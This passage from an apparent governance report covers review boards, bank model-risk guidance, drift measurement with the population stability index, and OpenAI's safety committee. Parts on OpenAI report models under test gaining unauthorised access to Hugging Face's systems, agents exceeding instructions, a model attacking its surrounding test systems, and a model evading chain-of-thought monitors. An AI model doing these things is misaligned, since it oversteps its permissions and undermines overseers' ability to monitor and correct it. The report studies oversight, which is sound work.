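The two finance boards were the most alike. Risk officers sat on them as part of their jobs, consulted data scientists when necessary, and worked mostly by reading documents rather than in meetings. Both organisations also had written policies, a named person responsible for algorithms, and outside audits or impact assessments. None of the other interviewees reported using such audits.

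The health boards varied more. One included experts in ethics, privacy, security, law and clinical care. Another required a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and called in others as needed. Three of the four relied on volunteers. Across all sectors, two interviewees said more colleagues had volunteered than their boards needed, while another had trouble getting volunteers to finish reviews on time. One health interviewee described an approval process of more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each, for a tool that connected to electronic health records.

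When the researchers asked what makes governance succeed, ten people mentioned fitting it into existing institutional bodies or methods. Six mentioned support from leaders, six the willingness of developers to take part, and six an established culture of regulation. This helps explain why the finance boards looked so settled, since a bank that already reviews its models can include AI in those reviews. A technology company may have to persuade its engineers that anyone should review their work.

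Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen of the 17 described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven of those interviewed said others saw governance as a cost because it slowed development. Some feared that reviewers would be the first to lose their jobs in a downturn. Two people, from finance and health, disagreed. They said their organisations would not compromise even when reviews were expensive, because their reputations depended on the welfare of customers or patients. Seven people also named ongoing monitoring as a challenge, and the researchers advise organisations to secure money for maintenance before deploying a system.

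Almost nobody could say whether their board worked. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools. One finance board counted overdue findings, and another took the absence of public failures as a sign of success. A board can do well on any of these measures without preventing any problems. The most useful measure for drift was the percentage of deployed tools whose quarterly or annual monitoring review was complete, but no one said what percentage would count as success.

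Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their interviews support only the weaker claim that people who work with such boards tend to prefer them to the alternatives. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of sectors and found them at conferences, on social media and through other participants, so the sample cannot show how common boards are. Technical staff may also know little about decisions made above them. The researchers did not compare the harm caused by algorithms in organisations with and without a board. The study is most useful as a description of eight working arrangements, because companies seldom publish such details.

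### How banks manage model risk

Banks had formal rules for reviewing models long before chatbots. In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance set out how a bank should control the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, so it covered simple credit scores as well as complex trading models.

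First, a bank was to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. It would record each model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. An oversight board could copy that last entry by listing an expiry date for every approval in a central list, so that no one has to remember that a review is due.

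The regulators wanted the next step, validation, done by people who had not built the model, did not plan to use it, and had no stake in the result. The validators examined the theory and data behind the model, monitored it in operation, and compared its predictions with actual outcomes. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was to reject the model or tightly restrict its use until the developers had corrected them.

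The regulators called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. Such criticism depends on incentives, competence and influence. Google's two Bard reviewers may have had the incentives and competence, but they lacked influence. The regulators also warned against relying on a model's users to report problems, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A sales manager whose bonus depends on new loans will quickly report a model that rejects too many applicants, but may never mention one that accepts too many.

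Monitoring started on the first day of use. Among other things, the bank was to record overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed the model's output. A high override rate often means that the model needs revision. This measure would suit hospitals too, since the committee would learn that doctors were dismissing nearly every alert even if none of them filed a complaint.

Change control was meant to stop anyone from altering a model unnoticed. Only approved people could change the code, and the bank had to log every change. Material changes needed validation before they took effect. The regulators also recommended running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes to see whether the new one was better. The bank was to review each model at least once a year, even if nothing had changed. Staff in charge of risk controls could restrict a model's use or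 grant exceptions to the validation rules, with deadlines and limits. Internal audit checked whether the whole system worked.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and the inventory, and applies the same principles to models bought from vendors. But the regulators dropped the annual review and the detailed wording on change control. Banks now decide how often to validate a model based on its purpose, its importance and how much it changes. If the business need is urgent, they can use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

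The regulators also said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The lighter approach is defensible because a yearly review of a stable, minor model takes up validators' time that could go to a new model that decides thousands of loans. In the 2026 text, regulators ask banks to concentrate on material models, which have a large effect on the business or an important purpose, and only to identify and watch the rest. But managers can put off a review more easily when it has no fixed date. Neither document includes data on how many failures these practices prevent, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. An oversight board could combine them by setting fixed expiry dates for important systems and monitoring the others more lightly.

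### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Banks commonly check for drift with the population stability index, which compares the mix of cases a model now receives with the mix it was built on. An analyst sorts the cases into groups, such as ranges of age or credit score, and calculates:

> PSI = the sum over all groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

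Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender built its model when 50% of applicants had high credit scores, 30% had medium scores and 20% had low ones. After a recession, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Credit score | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
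| Low | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

The index is about 0.24. When a group shrinks, its difference and logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive, and losses in one group cannot cancel gains in another. Both shares moved by 20 percentage points, but the low-score group contributes more than the high-score group because doubling from 20% to 40% is a larger relative change than falling from 50% to 30%.

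By custom, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change that deserves investigation, and anything above 0.25 as a major change that may require a new model. Some set the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. A bank using 0.25 would therefore investigate the lender's 0.24, while a bank using 0.2 would consider replacing the model. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance mentions the index or sets a numerical limit for drift.

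These thresholds are conventions because nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong decision. A shift of 0.15 could be trivial for a model that chooses advertisements and serious for one that sets drug doses. The index also depends on how the analyst groups the applicants. For the same applicants, it would be about 0.20 if the lender merged its high and medium groups and about 0.17 if it merged medium and low.

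The index also depends on the number of cases. With ten groups and only 100 people in each of the two samples, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, even if the population has not changed. With 10,000 people in each sample, the average is about 0.002. A small hospital that applied the bank's thresholds to a week of admissions would get constant false alarms, while a large bank might wait too long to react.

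The Michigan case shows the opposite danger. If an analyst had grouped patients at the 24 hospitals by whether they had an alert, the change that Wong and colleagues recorded three weeks into the pandemic would have given an index of about 0.10. Five weeks in, when 23% of patients had alerts, the index would have been about 0.14. Both are far below the customary limit of 0.25, yet nurses at Michigan had found the increase intolerable. An index based on the full range of scores might have been higher, but a committee that waited for it to reach the limit could easily have left the alert on.

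The index also doesn't measure whether a model's predictions are still correct. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* distinguishes data shift, which might follow from a new scanner, from concept shift, as when Covid-19 pneumonia appears alongside bacterial pneumonia. After a concept shift, the same input can mean something different. If the same number of patients had a fever in April as in January, the index for fever would be zero, even if the cause of most of those fevers had changed. An index calculated for one variable at a time can also miss a change in how variables combine. For example, the shares of old patients and of diabetic patients might both stay constant while more of the old patients have diabetes.

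The formula fails for a completely new group because it divides by the group's expected share, which is zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends largely on which number they choose. A better approach is to have a person investigate whenever a new group appears.

Not every shift does harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* compared hospital data over 14-day windows. At two hospitals, a more sensitive version of a common heart test caused no detectable shift, though such a change might be expected to confuse a model. At another, changes in how often doctors ordered certain other tests did cause a shift. Lists of risky events and statistical monitoring therefore catch different things, and a hospital needs both. It also needs to compare predictions with outcomes, which can take hours to appear for sepsis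 and years for a mortgage.

### Change control and withdrawal criteria

A measurement is useful only if someone has to act on it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for hospitals, proposes that the oversight body approve the monitoring measures, the review schedule and the update procedure before deployment. The hospital would keep its own record of which version is running instead of relying on the vendor's. New versions, new devices, and changes in the patient population or in how staff use the tool would each trigger a reassessment in proportion to the risk. Like Microsoft's factual questions, most of these triggers leave staff little room for judgement.

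Reviews also need to catch losses that build up over many small updates. If a team compares each version only with the one before it, a model could lose one percentage point of accuracy every month, pass every review and be 12 points worse after a year. *AEGIS* avoids this by comparing each update with a fixed earlier standard as well as a minimum level of safety. Depending on the results, the update is approved, conditionally approved, sent to clinical review or rejected. In a test on a sepsis model, one update went to clinical review because it had fallen behind the fixed standard. Automatic thresholds allow quick decisions, but people still have to choose them, and the board itself should approve that choice.

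Withdrawal criteria work best if the board writes them before it knows which product they will affect. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests setting an "alert budget", such as the expected number of alerts per clinician per shift, and a target for how many alerts lead to action. If alerts rise for a sustained period without a rise in action, the hospital must adjust the tool, change how staff use it, or consider removing it.

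A hospital could turn this into a rule, illustrated here with invented numbers. If a ward receives more than 12 sepsis alerts per nurse per shift for three days, or if fewer than one alert in 20 leads to treatment, the doctor on duty for clinical software pauses the alert that day. The committee meets within a week to decide whether to restart it. One person can pause the alert because delay is dangerous, but only the committee can restart it because the doctor on duty might be under pressure to restore a popular tool.

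The rule also has to cover what happens on the ward in the meantime. Patients can die if a hospital switches off a sepsis alert after nurses have stopped looking for sepsis themselves, so the hospital needs a manual checklist and staff who have practised with it. For other tools, it can return to the previous version if it has kept a copy and the vendor still allows its use. The hospital should check this before it signs the contract.

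### General-purpose models and agents

Most of these methods assume a model with a fixed task, a known set of inputs and a result that someone can later mark as right or wrong. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, often lack all three. They are also spreading quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32% in a survey the year before. Of those hospitals, 85% had models from third-party developers. The 2024 figures on monitoring cover only predictive AI, so they don't show how many hospitals check generative tools.

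The American bank regulators left generative AI and agents out of their 2026 guidance because the technology is new and changing fast. Each bank must decide on suitable controls for these systems under its general risk management. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, reported that the regulators planned to ask for information on both kinds of AI. Until the regulators issue more specific guidance, a bank may have a detailed procedure for validating its credit-scoring model but none designed for the chatbot that explains the scores to customers.

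The energy supplier could sort its chatbot's conversations by topic and calculate a stability index for the shares about bills, refunds and house moves. It also needs a fixed set of test questions with known correct answers, because those shares might stay constant while a new underlying model starts to misstate the tariffs. It should put the questions to the chatbot before every update and at regular intervals in between, in case the vendor has altered the model without telling anyone. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the company has to ask each one repeatedly and record how often the answer is wrong. It should keep some questions secret from the product team, which might otherwise tune the chatbot to pass.

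A fixed test becomes outdated as customers find new uses for the chatbot, so reviewers also have to read a sample of recent conversations and add new kinds of question to the test. They keep the old questions so that results remain comparable over time. Reading conversations is slower than calculating an index, but it may be the only way to discover that people have started using an open-ended system for something new, such as advice on debt.

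With an agent, the company has to monitor what the system does as well as what it says. Once the chatbot can grant refunds, a polite and accurate conversation may still end in a payment to the wrong person. The version record must include the agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as the name of the model, and any new permission should count as a material change. The agent may also change its own environment. If customers learn that a certain phrase reliably produces a refund, more of them will use it, and an approval based on how customers behaved in January will be out of date by July.

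Withdrawal is more complicated as well. An agent may be switched off partway through a task, after cancelling a customer's old contract but before starting the new one. The company needs a log of completed actions, a way to reverse them, and employees who can finish the rest. Removing a single permission is often an easier first step. For example, the chatbot could still answer questions about refunds, but a person would have to approve each payment.

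Hospitals face a further complication because their systems use one another's output. The most common use of generative AI in the 2025 survey was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. If a new version describes symptoms differently, any predictive model that reads those notes will receive different inputs, even though its code, users and patients have not changed. The committee would need an inventory of which systems depend on which, so that an update to the note-taking software also triggers a check of the models that read its notes.

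## OpenAI: an advisory group and a committee that can halt releases

At OpenAI, three parties share the decision whether a general-purpose model is safe to release and, sometimes, whether it is safe to keep training. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release.

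The committee is part of a board of directors, unlike the oversight boards at Google, Axon and Microsoft. Its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so management cannot dismiss them.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it safeguards against them. OpenAI limits it to risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company regularly tests for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

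Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

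A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a closer study, such as an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
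4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board of directors can reverse it.

Besides new products, OpenAI applies the framework to significant AI agents that only its employees use, major changes in how it offers an existing model, and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. If it is unclear whether a model needs a review, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Such a rule might have settled the argument over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

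The group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leaders can also make a decision without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster". Members are supposed to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. If a member repeatedly recommends delays, the leaders could decline to reappoint them at the end of their term without giving a reason.

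OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive material. Such a record might have settled the dispute over what Google's executives were told about Bard. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the group's advice, but the record would make it harder for them to claim later that they never received it.

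OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would slow down a company in a hurry, but OpenAI's own leaders judge whether it has met them.

### How the committee became independent

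In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board of directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to review decisions for which he was responsible.

Two new directors joined that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI. OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment in August. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September and Kolter became its chair. From then on, the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. According to OpenAI, the committee and the full board could also delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

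The committee's present powers come from the company's reorganisation in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation because it can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by members of two advocacy groups that criticised the reorganisation, went through them one by one. Four commitments in the California agreement define the committee's position:

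- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees the corporation's safety and security practices in "model development and deployment".
- Its chair may not be a director of the corporation but can observe that board's meetings.
- It can require the corporation to reduce risks, including by halting a release.
- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

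These commitments make the committee's power more durable than that of the earlier boards. Google could reorganise its reviewers at will, and Axon replaced its ethics board. If OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its orders, it would have to explain its decision to two attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but neither the contract nor the Foundation's resolution on the committee's authority is public. The exact wording matters because it determines what happens when the committee does nothing. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval, a model has to wait until the members decide, whereas if the committee can only halt a release, OpenAI can go ahead unless the members object in time.

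The Preparedness Framework does not reflect these changes because OpenAI wrote it six months before the reorganisation. It describes a committee that reviews decisions and a board that may reverse them, but not the committee's own power to stop a release.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases, he said, its requests for more information before its final review had delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

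This sworn testimony about particular events is stronger evidence than the examples Google and Microsoft chose to publish, but Kolter was describing his own committee. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed because of them. The company agreed to the committee's requests, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if the chief executive refused.

The requests for information may matter as much as the two formal delays. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that major releases normally wait for the committee. If so, a member can delay a launch by asking for missing test results, without calling a vote or accusing anyone of recklessness. Axon's ethics board could not delay the company's school drone announcement this way because Axon made it without showing the board the plan.

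### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then set stricter security requirements for work on Astra. By 18 August, some training and testing met these requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

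By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold: with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding systems instead of completing a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Both models ran without their normal production safeguards in that test, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

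OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever customers let the model use tools.

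This was a difficult judgement about remaining risk, the kind of decision for which an independent committee would be most useful. Yet neither of OpenAI's September posts mentions the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, states that the committee has the final say on releases of models such as Astra. That implies that the members cleared Astra, or at least did not stop it, but it does not show that they met, examined the evidence and voted.

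Critics also questioned whether OpenAI had kept its promise about Critical models. In the 2025 framework, the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had instead improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it had promised to halt development only until it specified the safeguards, and that it specified them in August while much of the work was on hold. On that reading, it probably kept its promise. But the company had only a few weeks to write the standard, apply it and declare that Astra had passed. If the committee reviewed the release, it had no earlier standard to check that conclusion against.

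### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

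The Associated Press calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes it as a choice not to release the model. Both attribute it to OpenAI. Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it, since the Preparedness Framework assigned it to Altman or his delegate. The Associated Press does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so there is no good reason to count GPT-6.1 as a model that the committee stopped.

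If management made the decision, the case is encouraging for a different reason, because researchers raised a concern and the company acted on it before the committee had to intervene. But the timing made caution easier. A week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day. Google's leaders were under the opposite pressure when they launched Bard. OpenAI's restraint in September is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if a competitor had just released a better model.

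### Does the committee oversee models under test?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not involve a release, so the committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented it.

OpenAI's employees had several chances to raise the alarm. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's account and news reports, writes that a team noticed unusual activity as early as May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After another problem on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The company reportedly took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

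Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. The members may have received regular reports and agreed that the tests could continue, or they may have learned of the problem only in July, when it was too late to prevent it.

On paper, the committee had the right to be told. The California agreement covers safety practices in the development of models as well as their deployment, and "development" is hard to read as excluding training and testing. It is less clear whether the committee can pause a training run. It can require the company to reduce risks, which could presumably include a pause, but the only example in the public summary is halting a release. OpenAI paused training more than once after the incident but has not attributed those pauses to the committee.

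The Preparedness Framework is harder to apply to this case. It covers agents that OpenAI deploys internally for its own staff to use, and models in development that OpenAI expects could cause severe harm at that stage. A model under test may fit neither description, because the company may not yet know what it can do. Microsoft and OpenAI had met a similar difficulty with the Bing test in India. The framework also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the intrusion at Hugging Face came nowhere near that.

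The gap also affected daily operations. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such tests and to similar training for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

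This is a good trigger because it gives named teams a deadline and requires a pause if they remain unsure. In June, staff instead had to decide that the evidence was strong enough to stop a test. But the new procedure, as OpenAI describes it, involves only its employees. The mandate could require the company to tell the committee within a day about any unauthorised action outside a test environment, even if it did no harm. With that rule, the committee would have known about the problem while the company was still deciding whether to resume.

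### Scope, staff and overlapping directors

The agreement gives the committee powers over "safety and security" without a public definition of either word, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish one. Kolter, who reads the words broadly, told the Associated Press that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation likewise describes the committee's governance as covering all of OpenAI.

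A chatbot that deepened its users' depression could therefore concern the committee, even though the harm would probably fall below the framework's threshold for severe harm. The committee would then need a source of evidence other than the Safety Advisory Group's usual reports. It is also unclear whether a broad description in an interview would help if management disputed a particular case. The critics asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

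Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about the members' time. All of them are part-time directors, and it found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Between 7 August and 28 September 2026, OpenAI identified a possible Critical model, paused part of the work on it, restarted its largest training run, released the model and held back its successor. A member with another full-time job would have struggled to read the technical evidence for all five decisions in less than eight weeks.

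The corporation must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. The details of this support are secret, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to reassure the critics when he testified in the Musk case. Asked about safety researchers at the Foundation, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The question was about research, and the committee doesn't need its own laboratory, but it does need someone who can tell whether the corporation's researchers have left something out.

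The critics also objected that almost the same people governed both organisations. When they wrote their report, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. Two directors who had joined both boards in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. By the critics' count, six of the ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Adam D'Angelo, an original member of the committee, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major customer.

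Directors who sit on both boards know the company's commercial plans and can object before it has spent money on them. The agreement requires them to ignore shareholders' interests when making safety decisions on either board. But a director who has supported a launch date at one meeting may find it awkward to delay the launch at the next, and a customer of OpenAI has its own reasons to want new models.

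OpenAI had agreed to appoint, by late October 2026, at least one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September it chose Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. He also joined the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both organisations, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. If the Foundation is right, OpenAI met its deadline. Two of the committee's five members would then sit only on the Foundation's board, assuming the other members have not changed since 2024.

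Christiano's appointment also answers part of the criticism about expertise. He previously evaluated advanced models at a US government centre that tests them. He remains an adviser there but has withdrawn from all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI. He is also unlikely to be complacent about risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these figures subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

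Adding another part-time member does not give the committee a staff. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify, but so far they can verify very little about the committee. The California agreement requires an annual public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. The critics asked the company to use the first report to disclose when the committee had delayed a model, what it had learned about security incidents and how much help it had received.

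### Two frameworks with different scopes

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks differ in scope and requirements.

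| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
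| Models | Models before release, significant internal agents, some models in development | Mainly models already available outside the company |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI may use them |
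| Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions about models | Receives important changes to the framework |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one, which is fair with regard to internal models and the promise to halt development. The critics also note that OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, whereas the stricter promises appear only in a policy it adopted voluntarily. A company under pressure might treat the enforceable document as its real obligation.

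In other respects the newer framework is broader. A cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage would count as severe under the newer definition but not the older one. The newer framework also covers manipulation, such as operations to influence an election, although OpenAI considers its methods for that risk exploratory. An oversight board that wants the widest protection would have to combine the newer framework's lower threshold for harm with the older one's coverage of internal models.

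The Frontier Governance Framework is also more specific about when a risk assessment needs updating. For models under EU rules, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think the old assessment no longer holds, for example because of further training that changes a model's abilities, a riskier use of the model, or a serious incident. OpenAI must also consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception suits a company that releases models often, but many customers may still be using the older model.

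Several parts of OpenAI share responsibility for these reviews. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee risks for EU purposes, and the company refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for its decisions on releases. OpenAI promises to notify the appropriate internal teams of safety incidents but does not name the Safety and Security Committee among them.

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra. It does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November. It had described new practices elsewhere, most recently in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. That division suits the problem better than a framework built around release. But a list of practices does not specify who may accept a risk or when the committee must be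 told about it, and the 2025 framework remained the main public source on the first question.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

The committee can also learn about problems from staff. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, sent it a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also addressed the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the firings were a matter for the committee because the firings had made other employees afraid to raise safety concerns or work with outside experts.

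Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent group that tests AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Both wrote that they had acted in good faith within the rules at the time, some of which the company was making up as the investigation went on. Balesni also said he had discussed his work with directors and senior executives. Jasmine Wang wrote that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a model design that is harder to monitor.

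This is the employees' account, and they do not quote the company's reasons for dismissing them. Their denials suggest that the accusations concerned contact with outsiders, leaks and access to confidential messages. OpenAI may have evidence that contradicts their account, and it has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets during a security investigation. In its Preparedness Framework, the company makes a general promise that any employee can raise concerns about possible violations and that it will investigate them. The letter alone does not establish whether the dismissals were fair or were related to the researchers' views on safety.

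The researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked the company to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

The first two requests fall within the committee's remit on almost any reading. It is less clear whether the dismissals do, because they are employment decisions that may affect safety, and the public summary of the agreement does not mention complaints from staff. The Safety Advisory Group could do little about the dismissals, since the company's executives choose its members. Schuett and colleagues warned that serving as a contact for whistleblowers is delicate. Accepting every complaint could turn the committee into an appeals court for ordinary disputes, but if it accepted none, it would depend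 on management for nearly all its information.

The committee could ask management, in confidence, which written rule each researcher had broken and whether other employees had done the same without punishment, without having to decide whether to reinstate anyone. It could also interview the remaining safety staff without their managers present. A better mandate would have required OpenAI to notify the committee before dismissing anyone working on a safety investigation, so that members could hear from that employee before the employee lost access to the evidence.

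## Anthropic: a responsible officer, the directors and an outside trust

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. Unlike OpenAI, the company has no committee with an explicit power to halt releases. The board of directors supervises management, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. The trust usually hears about a particular risk decision only after management has made it.

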